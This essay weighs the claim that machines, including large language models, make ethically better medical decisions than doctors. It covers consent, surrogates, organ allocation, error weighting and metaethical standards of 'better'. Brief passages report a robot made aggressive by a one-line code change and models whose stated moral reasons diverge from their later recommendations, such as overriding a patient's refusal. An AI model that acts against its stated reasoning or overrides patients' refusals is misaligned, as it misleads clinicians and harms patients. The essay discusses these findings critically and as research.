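# Judging the Claim That a Machine Makes Ethically Better Medical Decisions Than Humans

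## Ethical decisions in medicine and the machines that make or advise on them

An ethical decision in medicine is a choice that the medical facts leave open. A scan can show that a tumour has spread, but it can't determine whether the patient should have another round of chemotherapy, who should choose for her if she is unconscious, or whether her sister may know the result. People have always made these choices, but since the mid-2000s researchers have also built computer programs to advise on them. Some people now claim that a machine can make such decisions better than doctors, families or hospital ethics committees do. Judging that claim requires knowing something about the decisions, the people who make them now, and the machines, which differ from one another more than the word "machine" suggests.

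### The decisions

Most treatment requires the patient's consent, and an adult who understands the choice may refuse even a treatment that would save his life. Doctors face a harder decision when it is unclear whether he understands, or when he said one thing last week and another today. Doctors also owe their patients confidentiality, which is harder to honour when silence puts somebody else in danger, for example if a man with HIV will not tell his wife.

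*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) summarises studies of doctors in which ethical difficulty often involved patients who could not decide for themselves, disagreement in the family or the end of life. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes a simple case of this sort that the bioethicist Craig Klugman made up to try on a chatbot. A patient is unconscious and will die without an intervention, nobody can find any family or friends, and the question is who should decide. In an emergency, doctors normally treat first and ask later. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* has a harder variant, in which the patient also lacks both the capacity to decide and a surrogate (a person who decides for a patient who cannot), but the question is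 whether to withdraw treatment. Treating first doesn't resolve this case, because the dispute is about whether to continue treatment.

When a treatment is scarce, giving it to one patient means denying it to another. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon whom the hospital woke at 3 a.m. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney, because the chance that it would work was falling. He was groggy, could not review the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States were then waiting for a kidney. Doctors face the same kind of choice when there are too few intensive care beds.

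### Who decides now

Patients ordinarily make medical decisions with a doctor's help, an ideal called shared decision-making. In *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) derive four duties for doctors from this ideal: understand the patient's condition and options, rely on trustworthy evidence, understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs, and explain all this so that the patient can take part. One patient will accept heavy side effects for a few more months of life and another will not, and a doctor's expertise does not make either choice wrong. The claim that a machine decides "better than doctors" therefore needs care, because some decisions, such as a competent patient's refusal of treatment, belong to the patient rather than the doctor.

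If a patient has lost the capacity to decide, doctors look for an advance directive, a document in which the patient said beforehand what treatment to give or withhold. Often there is none, and a surrogate, usually a relative, is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. If the patient named no surrogate, the law typically requires the hospital to find one from a list of relatives and friends, as the bioethicist Kenneth Goodman notes in the University of Miami piece.

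When these people disagree or are at a loss, they can ask for a clinical ethics consultation, in which trained staff or a committee advise on the case. The best figures come from the United States. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) surveyed a sample of 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018 for *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* and got replies from 462. They estimate that 86.3% of general hospitals had a consultation service and that these services handled about 68,000 cases a year, nearly double the number in 2000, though the median hospital handled three. In the earlier survey, only 5% of the people doing consultations had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and their level of education had not changed since. The share of hospitals that formally evaluated their service had fallen from 28.0% to 19.1%. A study testing whether a machine outperforms ethics consultation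 would therefore compare it with a practice that is rare, uneven and not formally evaluated in most hospitals.

*Who am I to Say?* (2026), a paper on training ethics consultants, argues that they now negotiate conflicts more than they offer recommendations of their own, and that this is regrettable. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians' Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful*, reports on interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic centres, some of whom found ethics committees unhelpful and avoided them.

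Scarce organs are allocated largely by rules. Most kidney exchanges use medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list, according to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg. Many members of the public whom their team surveyed would also consider the number of a patient's dependents, any record of violent crime, and whether the patient's own conduct caused the disease. People make the moral decision in advance, when they choose which factors such a rule should include.

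### Principles that conflict

People usually argue about such cases using the four principles of the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Respect for autonomy means letting people who can decide for themselves do so. Beneficence means doing the patient good, non-maleficence means not doing harm, and justice means treating people fairly, especially when sharing out scarce resources.

Suppose a woman of forty is bleeding heavily after an accident. A transfusion would almost certainly save her. She is lucid and refuses blood because she is a Jehovah's Witness, knowing that she will probably die and leave two small children. Autonomy is a reason to respect her refusal, and beneficence is a reason to transfuse. Non-maleficence supports both choices, because death is a harm and so is forcing on her something she regards as a grave sin. Justice has little bearing unless her treatment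 takes a bed that another patient needs.

The four principles have no fixed ranking. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* that autonomy often takes precedence in practice when the principles conflict. Most doctors would let this woman refuse a transfusion, but if she were nine years old, or confused from loss of blood, most would transfuse her. Beauchamp and Childress accept that any of the four principles can give way, which makes the framework believable but also, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe, hard to program into a computer.

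The principles draw on older theories about what makes an act right. Consequentialist theories hold that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone it affects. Duty-based theories hold that some acts, such as lying or breaking a promise, are wrong even when they would bring better results, though theorists differ over whether such duties have exceptions. Virtue-based theories start from character and hold that the right act is what an honest, compassionate and just person would do. In the transfusion case, a consequentialist would want to count the interests of the two children, whereas many defenders of duty would say that those interests do not justify holding their mother down.

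### Four kinds of machine

A purpose-built ethics adviser takes a description of a case and returns a recommendation. Part of the attraction is cost, since even a small consultation service has to recruit, pay and manage specialists, as *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* points out. Designers can try to write in general principles, but words like "justice" are too vague to program, and a simple principle can misfire badly. For example, a computer whose only aim was to minimise suffering and death in the long run might kill everyone now. Designers can instead train the program on many human judgements, but it may then predict what people would say without giving any reason they would recognise. No adviser of this kind had reached patients when Benzinger and colleagues searched the literature in September 2022. MedEthEx, from 2006, never got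 past testing, and METHAD, from 2022, was a proof of concept.

A preference predictor has the narrower job of estimating which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen, using the patient's characteristics and data on what other people want. One proposal would also draw on health records and social media. The designers make the moral judgement that patients should get what they would have chosen, and the program only estimates what that choice would have been. In 2022 every predictor in the review was still a proposal. Two years later, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024), still described clinical ethics as largely unaffected by advances in AI.

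Allocation formulas, by contrast, already help to decide who gets treatment. Some rank the patients on a waiting list. Others arrange exchanges between donors who can't give to the person they want to help. For example, a husband wants to give his wife a kidney and a sister wants to give one to her brother, but neither pair has matching blood types. If each donor is a match for the other recipient, they can swap. When the pool of donors and patients is large, no one could work out the best set of matches by hand, so transplant centres use algorithms. People still choose the criteria that the algorithms apply.

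The large language model (LLM) is the newest of the four and the only one not built for this purpose. Developers train it on large amounts of text, and it answers questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, including medical ethics. When Klugman put his cases to Google's Gemini in 2024, it recommended an ethics consultation every time, and its answers became less certain as he added detail. Later models will give a definite answer if the user insists. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 short invented cases. The researchers demanded a yes or no and got a usable answer 897 times out of 900.

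Both the public and doctors use LLMs for health. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, found that people consult chatbots about health for reasons ranging from getting a diagnosis to understanding lab results, and generally find the answers useful. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyses over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026 alone. Doctors use specialised medical chatbots mostly to keep up with research, but also to draft notes, according to Ruprecht's *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (2026).

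Nobody seems to have counted how many of these questions are ethical. Ethical questions are hard to separate from the rest, since a daughter who asks what a feeding tube would do for her mother may be asking whether to refuse it. According to the headline of Kusterbeck's 2024 article, clinicians are already turning to AI for ethical decisions, but the article itself reports ethicists' worries that they might and gives no figures. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, one participant thought that AI had no morals and that ethics "stays completely with us". The volume of health questions is not good evidence that hospitals have begun to hand moral questions over to AI.

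### Why machines might do better, and why people doubt it

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the most careful argument that a machine could do better, starting with the example of a surgeon making a decision at 3 a.m. They argue that people's moral judgements go wrong through ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, strong emotion and bias. People themselves regard these as sources of error, since they cite them when criticising the judgements of others. Committees make such errors too, because members rarely have time to read everything, listen to some colleagues more than others, and fall into groupthink. A suitable program could take in far more information, would not tire or forget, and would have no favourites among the patients.

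The researchers' plan for building such a machine uses kidney allocation as the test case. They ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. In preliminary surveys the vast majority ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth, and almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the list and the likelihood of success, but people disagreed about criminal records and dependents. The researchers then construct pairs of patients in which the accepted features favour different patients, and participants choose one patient or flip a coin. Machine learning fits a model to each person's choices. Finally, the researchers correct the model by measuring how judgements change when people receive more information or face fewer details at once, and by leaving out the features that people themselves regard as biases. A surgeon could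 then consult a model of his own judgement with the ignorance, confusion and bias taken out. He would still make the decision, but he could be more confident if the model's choice matched his and would have reason to stop and think if it differed.

The proposal is attractive because it avoids having to pick a moral theory, but it is still mostly a plan. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have not tested all the corrections, and they admit that it may be hard to tell a confused judgement from one that rightly responds to context. If a surgeon's considered values are bad, the system would reproduce them more consistently. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not claim otherwise, since they treat even the judgements of a fully informed and impartial observer as evidence of what is right, not a guarantee of it.

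There is now some evidence on how consistently models answer. Mitsuyama and colleagues put each case to each model three times, and the share of cases with the same answer every time ranged from 85% for DeepSeek-R1 to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. They used a setting that suppresses random variation, which makes the models look more consistent, and they tested no humans for comparison. Llama-3-8B also differed most from the other models, endorsing the proposed action in 16.7% of its answers, compared with 39% to 44% for the other four, so a model's consistency does not show that its answers are right.

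A common doubt about the claim is that ethical decisions are hard to check. A biopsy can show that a diagnosis was mistaken, but no such test exists for the decision to stop treatment. Mitsuyama and colleagues set no correct answers, so they cannot say whether a model's decision was wrong. Any two of the five models gave different answers in about one in five comparisons, so a hospital's choice of supplier could change the advice it got, and the study gives no basis for preferring one supplier. Benzinger and colleagues find that specialists have not agreed on how to measure the quality of ordinary ethics consultation either, which makes it hard to establish that a machine improves on it.

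Their review of 44 papers is the fullest catalogue of the reasons for and against using predictors, most of which concern autonomy. Supporters expect predictors to help incapacitated patients get the treatment they would have wanted and to relieve surrogates of some of the strain. They also see a benefit for small hospitals and practices that have no ethicist. Critics reply that a prediction from social and demographic data reduces a person to a statistical correlation, and that an algorithm that does well on average can still fail an individual patient. They also worry that surrogates may lose confidence when a prediction contradicts their own judgment, that clinicians who stop working through hard cases may lose the skill, and that a hospital might tune the predictions to suit its budget. Only one of the papers rested on empirical research. Developers had built only one of the five tools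 discussed, and had tried it only in hypothetical settings.

The other standing doubt is who is responsible for the decision. Gundersen and Bærøe ask who is to blame when a doctor acts on a machine's output and the patient suffers: the doctor, the hospital that adopted the system, its designers, or the algorithm itself. A doctor who doesn't understand how the machine produced its output also can't explain it to the patient. Letting a human make the final decision helps less than one might hope. De Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, points out that a doctor who follows the machine into a bad outcome shares responsibility with the institution and the vendor, while one who overrules it and gets a bad outcome may look reckless. An ethics committee also spreads responsibility, but a family can ask its members to explain their reasoning. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute,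 warns that patients who take their questions straight to a chatbot may bypass clinicians altogether.

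## Stating the claim so that it could turn out false

People who expect machines to do better often state the claim so loosely that no evidence could count against it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, quote two early examples. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few humans live flawlessly as moral saints but that a robot could, and in 2001 the philosopher Eric Dietrich proposed leaving the planet to machines that would be "a vast improvement over us". Later versions are not much more precise. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to extend human thinking, cites a proposal by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu for a moral adviser that is better informed, and better at processing information, than any human moral expert. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) expects a future superintelligence to reason about morality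 at a level no human can match, and adds that machine ethics becoming incomprehensible to humans would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived. Together, these two ideas make the claim impossible to refute, because a decision that appalled every doctor and patient could be taken as proof that the machine's moral reasoning had surpassed theirs.

"Ethically better than humans" leaves five things unspecified: which decisions, which humans, in what respect, by what standard, and how to combine results across cases.

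### Filling the blanks

The claim has to specify the kind of decision, because a program that ranks kidney patients well may be hopeless at judging whether a frightened man means his refusal. It also has to specify who is supposed to be deciding. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), a study of LLMs on 208 short clinical cases, found that the models leaned heavily towards justice, but that the decision-maker named in the case affected their choice of values more than the facts about the patient did. They favoured justice when a committee was to decide, but shifted towards autonomy and beneficence when the decision fell to an individual or a team. The same model could therefore seem to put either rationing or the patient's wishes first, depending on a few words in the case description.

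The choice of comparator can settle the result before the study begins. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surgeon at 3 a.m. is easier to beat than the same surgeon at noon with the charts in front of him, or a good ethics committee that has time to talk. For an incapacitated patient, the natural comparator may be the surrogate. A hospital should care most about how the machine compares with whoever would decide if it did not buy the machine, and in a small hospital that may well be one tired doctor. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines claims that language programs outperform people and concludes that those claims lack adequate support. It recommends that researchers report how many people they tested, what training and guidelines those people had, whether the human score is an average or a majority vote, and how far apart the best and worst people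 were. The use of voting matters because five doctors who vote can do better than any one of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, also calls for reporting any differences between the humans' test and the machine's.

A study of clinical errors, not ethical ones, shows why it matters whom the machine is compared with. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and had specialists and other doctors rate thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. In April 2026 they gave 101 generalist doctors six cases each: two without AI, two with the model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Doctors with access to AI did better than those without it, but still scored below the leading models working alone. Doing nothing carried a potential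 for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the individual models. The leading models therefore beat both inaction and generalists, with or without AI, but the study doesn't show that they beat specialists, because no specialists took the test.

The choice of what to compare also matters, because two programs can reach the same verdict for quite different reasons. Van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015) describe such a case in *Machine Medical Ethics*, a collection they edited. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who build machines meant to behave ethically, had designed a program that weighs duties against one another. Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas replied with a utilitarian alternative, which judges acts by the pleasure and suffering they produce, and showed that it could give the same verdict in the Andersons' own medical case. Scoring only that verdict would not distinguish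 the two programs, although they might disagree about the next patient.

Scoring a model's stated reasons has the opposite weakness. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which models' stated moral positions diverged from their later decisions. For example, a model may write a sound paragraph on autonomy and then recommend overriding a patient's refusal of treatment.

Comparing verdicts and reasons still leaves out how the decision-maker treats the patient. In the same collection, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that good care depends on carers' skill in engaging carefully with patients. Two doctors may both rightly decide to disclose a cancer, but one of them may do it hurriedly in a corridor. The comparison could also include results, though a bad decision sometimes turns out well by luck.

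The fourth blank is the reference standard. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, on 986 questions drawn from 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive medicine. All the models were poor at citing the rules and expressing empathy, and the study concluded that they were unsafe for counselling patients on their own. By that standard, "better" means closer to Chinese rules, so a model that failed this test might pass one based on another country's rules.

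Many studies use human judgments as the standard instead. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that this implicitly assumes that the humans are better than any model trained on their judgments. If the right answer is by definition whatever the doctors chose, the doctors score 100% and the machine can at best tie. The claim can come out true only if the standard is independent of the doctors being tested. The standard should also be independent of the machine, because a program trained to imitate ethicists has an advantage over doctors when ethicists mark the answers.

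### Better decisions, a better agent, better practice

Even a fully specified claim about a machine's decisions is easy to confuse with the claim that the machine is a better moral agent than a human, or the claim that medical care would improve if hospitals used it.

A moral agent, in the ordinary sense, acts on its own understanding of right and wrong and can answer for what it does. The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit ethical agents, which designers build to avoid bad outcomes, from explicit ones, which reason with ethical considerations, and from full ones, which have consciousness, intentions and free will. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield counted only a handful of minimal explicit agents at the time and regarded full agents as a distant prospect. His co-authors the Andersons say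 that their own machines are not full ethical agents. They consider this an advantage, because they don't want a machine that can choose to act unethically and they want its designers and builders to be blamed for any bad behaviour.

A program therefore doesn't have to be an agent to decide well. A formula that never moves the surgeon's friend up the kidney list may allocate kidneys better than the surgeon does, but it deserves no credit for resisting a temptation it never had. A conscientious doctor working from the wrong chart can also make a terrible decision without being a worse person for it.

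Whether a machine improves medical practice depends on what people do with its advice. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 often gave the doctors appropriate recommendations that they left out of their plans. If the doctors had adopted all of these recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, because the doctors and the model made different mistakes. So a machine that decides better than doctors may improve practice only a little, and one that decides no better could still improve it if it catches what they miss.

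Using such a machine could also make medical practice worse. Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. A fault in a widely used machine could recur in every hospital that had it until somebody noticed, whereas doctors' errors are scattered across many people.

### The critique by van Wynsberghe and Robbins

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons people give for building machines that reason morally without human input at the time. One is that such machines would reason better than humans because they would be impartial, unemotional, consistent and never tired.

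Van Wynsberghe and Robbins first object that programming a machine to learn the right answers requires some account of how anyone comes to know what is right, and every such account faces serious philosophical objections. "Better" also requires a standard of moral truth, which they take to mean truths that hold whatever people think or want, and that people can discover. If a machine found moral truths that no human had known, we would have to take its superiority on faith. Consistency is a benefit only when the consistent answer is right, and a moral dilemma does not end in a win or a loss as a game of chess does. They add that a machine without emotions may lack something necessary for moral judgment.

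They then grant, for the sake of argument, that machines reason better, but deny that this would clearly be a good reason to use them. Aristotle thought that people have to practise moral judgment to live well. If he was right, people could lose a skill they need by handing that judgment to machines.

Poulsen and colleagues wrote their paper as a reply, but the eight disagree with one another. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas answers the point about truth by saying that few of us would dismiss human rights as a fiction, so we already have a minimum standard for machines. He thinks humans fail morally mostly because they are tempted to favour themselves and their own group, not because they don't know the norms, and that a machine could lack this temptation. The Andersons would derive a machine's principles from cases on which ethicists agree, and would not let machines act alone where ethicists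 disagree. Erica Neely, also a philosopher, observes that we don't make people wait for settled principles before making decisions. But she doubts that machines would do better than humans, except perhaps at keeping all the relevant factors in mind. Winfield is not persuaded that even a full ethical agent would do better.

The demand for moral truths independent of all human attitudes seems too strong. A hospital can find out whether a machine overrides patients' clear refusals less often than its doctors do, even if it hasn't settled what moral truth is. It still has to justify treating those overrides as errors. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that many people who deny objective moral truth still think a judgment is faulty if it rests on ignorance or bias.

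The Andersons' reply works, but it narrows the claim. If machines may act alone only where ethicists agree, nobody has shown that they are better than humans in contested cases, which are the ones doctors tend to send to an ethics committee.

The worry about lost skill concerns practice, and scoring decisions could not settle it. Adam Poulsen compares it to Socrates's fear that writing would ruin people's memories. Neely thinks people won't hand over all their moral decisions, just as they don't hand all their arithmetic to a calculator. Both replies are analogies without evidence about clinicians.

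### Adding up the errors

Suppose doctors and a machine decide the same 200 invented cases, and everyone accepts the reference standard. A mild error might be telling a patient her test result a day late because her son asked the doctor to wait. A grave error might be putting a competent patient on a ventilator after he has clearly refused it. The doctors make 30 errors, 2 of them grave, and the machine makes 14, 6 of them grave.

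The machine gets 93% of its decisions right and the doctors get 85%, but the machine makes three times as many grave errors. If a mild error counts as 1 and a grave error as *w*, the doctors' errors total 28 + 2*w* and the machine's total 8 + 6*w*, where a lower total is better. The totals are equal when *w* is 5, so the machine is better if *w* is below 5 and worse if it is above 5.

| Weight of a grave error (*w*) | Doctors' total | Machine's total |
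|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 |
| 5 | 38 | 38 |
| 8 | 44 | 56 |
| 24 | 76 | 152 |

The 200 cases don't determine *w*, which expresses a moral judgment about how much worse one wrong is than another. Few people would think that forcing a ventilator on someone is only five times as bad as telling him something a day late. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe clinical harms at 1, 8 and 24, and the last two rows of the table come from these weights. They chose the weights because the ranking of the systems stayed stable under them. That is a sensible way to build a league table, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

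A researcher who picks the weight after seeing the results can make either side win. The remedy is to fix it beforehand, or else to publish the errors by severity along with the weight at which the answer flips, so that readers can apply their own. (Counts as small as 2 and 6 may also differ by chance, which is a separate problem.)

### Errors that should not be weighed

Any finite weight implies that enough small wrongs are worse than one grave one. At a weight of 24, twenty-five late test results count as worse than one forced ventilation. Many people would reject that and say that a decision-maker must never treat a competent patient against a clear refusal, however good the rest of its record.

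Absolute rules have a poor reputation, partly because of Kant, who seems to have held that one may not lie even to save a friend from an assassin. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think that most people would reject the judgments such rules produce. A ban on overriding a competent patient's clear refusal is easier to defend because it is much narrower. Much of the difficulty is instead in deciding when it applies, since doctors can disagree about whether the patient was competent and the refusal clear.

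An outright ban works badly as a way of scoring, though. If one grave error disqualifies a decision-maker, the doctors in the example are disqualified too, and nobody is left to treat the patients. A softer version compares grave errors first and uses mild ones only to break ties. The doctors then do better, with two grave errors to the machine's six, which seems right. But a machine that made three grave errors and no others would lose to doctors who got all 200 cases wrong, if only two of their errors were grave.

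A ban also has to cover failures to act, because a rule that forbade only wrongful treatment would favour a machine that never recommended treatment, even for patients who wanted to live. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study.

The most reasonable test requires the machine to make no more grave errors than the comparator and to have a lower weighted total. In the example, the machine fails the first requirement whatever the value of *w*. An outright ban makes more sense as a limit on what the hospital lets the machine decide. If all six of the machine's grave errors were overridden refusals, the hospital could send every case with a refusal to a doctor and use the machine for the others. The hospital would then need to claim only that the machine is better at those.

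### A claim that could be false

Take the sentence "AI makes more ethical decisions than doctors." A version that someone could test might read:

> When an adult in this hospital refuses life-sustaining treatment, this version of this model is wrong less often than the attending doctors about whether to honour the refusal, and makes no more grave errors than they do. The model has the same information as the attending doctor. A panel marks each verdict against the country's law on consent and capacity, without knowing who gave it. All wrong verdicts count equally in the total. A grave error is treating a patient who has capacity and has clearly refused, or letting a patient die who lacked capacity and would have wanted treatment.

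Some people will object to using the law as the standard because laws can be unjust, but the standard is at least explicit. The claim does not cover decisions about kidneys, the work of ethics committees, or bedside manner. It would be false if the machine got as many verdicts wrong as the doctors did, or if it made even one more grave error than they did.

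## What could make one decision ethically better than another

Comparing a machine's verdicts with the law on consent shows whether the machine follows that law. It shows that the machine decides *ethically* better only if following the law is right. Anyone who claims that a machine decides better therefore has to explain what "better" means, and philosophers fundamentally disagree about that.

### Four accounts of "better"

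In the early 1960s most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, but by the end of the 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. If a machine in 1961 had told every patient who wanted to know, would it have decided better than the doctors? The answer depends partly on what morality is.

Moral realists hold that there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If patients were entitled to the truth, the machine was right and the doctors were wrong, even if everyone alive in 1961 would have sided with the doctors. For a realist, a machine makes ethically better decisions than humans if its decisions match the moral facts more often.

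Even if a machine made ethically better decisions than humans, it would be hard to recognise that it did. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) compare moral judgment with face recognition. A program trained on clear photographs of a person can learn to identify that person in photographs too blurred for people to recognise. Researchers can check its answers because they know independently who is in each picture. If the program recognises Barack Obama even when blurred, but fails on clear pictures of the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, they learn where to trust it. In a disputed moral case they have no such check, so they can't tell whether the machine is right, as with the blurred Obama, or wrong, as with Rudd.

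People could still recognise a good argument. If the machine's output had included the argument that patients who don't know they are dying can't put their affairs in order, the doctors could have judged it for themselves, much as mathematicians can check a proof none of them would have found. But they would have been relying on the argument, not on the machine's authority. Without an argument they could follow, the doctors could not have told a correct verdict from a mistake.

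Constructivists hold that the right act is the one allowed by principles that suitably placed people would agree to. These people are usually well informed and unable to tilt the principles in their own favour, perhaps because they don't know whether they will be the doctor or the patient. By this standard, a machine makes better decisions than humans if its decisions are closer to what such people would accept. Researchers can approximate the conditions by giving people the facts, hiding from them which patient they would be, and seeing what they agree on. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's plan for correcting judgments about kidney allocation is somewhat similar, although they don't present it as constructivism. The results of such studies are only evidence of what suitably placed people would accept, because no real group is fully informed or impartial, and constructivists disagree about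 which conditions matter.

Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong by the norms of some community. On this view, a machine can make ethically better decisions than humans by following the community's norms more reliably than its members do. This is the easiest kind of superiority to recognise, because researchers can find out what the norms are. But whoever claims the machine is better has to choose the community, and for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, the norms of her congregation and those of the surgical team may differ. Relativism also rules out a machine being ethically ahead of its community's norms. By the norms of American medicine in 1961, a machine that told patients the truth would have been doing worse than the doctors who withheld it.

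Expressivists hold that someone who calls a decision better is endorsing it, not describing a fact about it. On this view, "The machine decides better than doctors" expresses a preference for the machine's way of deciding. Recognising that it decides better means coming to endorse its decisions after thinking them through. Some endorsements are still better than others, since a person may have misread the case, or may reject the same reasoning when it affects his own mother. But two people who have the facts right and are consistent may still disagree, and no further fact will settle which of them is right. Expressivists also have trouble explaining what it is to be unsure whether an act is wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) regard this as a significant problem for the wider family of theories that includes expressivism.

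A realist or a constructivist can therefore think a machine could be right even if every living person disagreed with it, but a relativist cannot. Anyone who predicts that machines will discover moral truths humans have missed assumes that relativism is false, usually without arguing for it.

### Correcting the standard

Whichever account is correct, a study needs an answer key, and the people who write it can make mistakes. The usual method for correcting those mistakes is reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. It starts with confident judgments about particular cases and principles that seem to explain them. Where a judgment and a principle conflict, one revises whichever there is less reason to keep, and continues until the judgments and principles agree.

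Suppose a panel's answer key requires doctors to follow every advance directive. A woman wrote, while well, that she wanted no antibiotics if she developed dementia. She now has dementia, seems to enjoy her days, and has caught pneumonia. If the panel members are confident that she should get antibiotics, they have to limit that rule. If they can't find a limit they would also accept in other cases, they may have to give up their judgment that she should be treated.

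The panel can revise its answer key when a machine's verdict conflicts with the key but comes with a reason the panel can't answer. Doctors' verdicts must be able to prompt revisions too, or the key will shift towards the machine's answers. The panel should then score both sides on new cases, because revising the key to fit the machine's answers will inflate the machine's score on the old ones.

Reflective equilibrium can't guarantee a correct answer key. People who start from very different judgments may end up with different principles, and a group that shares a prejudice may only make the prejudice more coherent.

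### Whether a comparison needs a complete theory

People may be able to judge one decision better than another without knowing what a perfectly ethical decision would be, though a sceptic may object that the comparison requires this knowledge, and therefore a complete moral theory. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected a similar demand about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He saw "no analytical connection" between comparing two options and identifying the best one (quoted in La Vie des idées). In the political theorist Laura Valentini's summary, knowing what a perfectly just society looks like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing imperfect ones. In Sen's analogies, recounted by openDemocracy, people can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is higher still, and thinking the *Mona Lisa* the most perfect picture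 in the world does not help them rank a Picasso against a Van Gogh.

Estlund (2016) argues in *Just and Juster* that people could rank options from less just to more just without drawing a line between just and unjust. Similarly, a hospital might learn that a machine handles refusals better than its doctors do without knowing whether either handles them acceptably.

The mountain analogy makes comparison look too easy, however, because height has only one dimension. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that comparing options includes deciding how to weigh different principles against one another, and argues that this does require an ideal theory. If one decision respects the patient's wishes more and another does him more good, ranking them requires some view of how much his wishes and his good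 each matter.

That is a good objection to the idea that comparisons need no theory, but it doesn't show that every comparison needs a complete theory. If two doctors give the same treatment with the same result, and only one of them asks the patient first, we can tell who did better without weighing autonomy against beneficence. Outlook India's *'Doing' Justice*, a review of Sen's book, describes his aim as partial rankings, which order some pairs of options and leave others unranked.

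### Pairs with no better member

A pair might remain unranked because nobody has worked out the answer yet. It might also have no better member to find.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) starts from the observation that one thing is never simply better than another, only better in some respect. That respect may cover everything relevant to the choice. Chang thinks two things can be comparable in that respect even when neither is better and they are not equally good, which most people assume is impossible.

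Her later paper *Hard Choices* has a medical example in which a patient must choose between two cures, one causing severe pain for a week and the other a moderate headache for a year. He is the authority on which is worse for him, and he may judge that neither is. If the headache were a day shorter, it would clearly be better than the original headache, but he might still judge that it is no better than the week of severe pain. If the two original options had been equally bad, even that small improvement would have made the headache the better option, so they were not equal, even though neither was better.

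Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang replies with a second argument, about whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She supposes that neither was, and that they weren't equally creative. She then imagines a long series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly worse than the last in a single respect. The series ends with a dreadful sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart was obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. A small change in one respect can't make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable to each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is better and they aren't equal, some fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par".

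The argument looks like the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so nobody is ever bald. Chang anticipates this objection and argues that her cases don't depend on vague words. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, answers that "comparable with" is itself vague, and that Chang's defence blocks only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. The worry seems justified, since a long enough series of small changes can cross a blurred boundary without any single step looking wrong.

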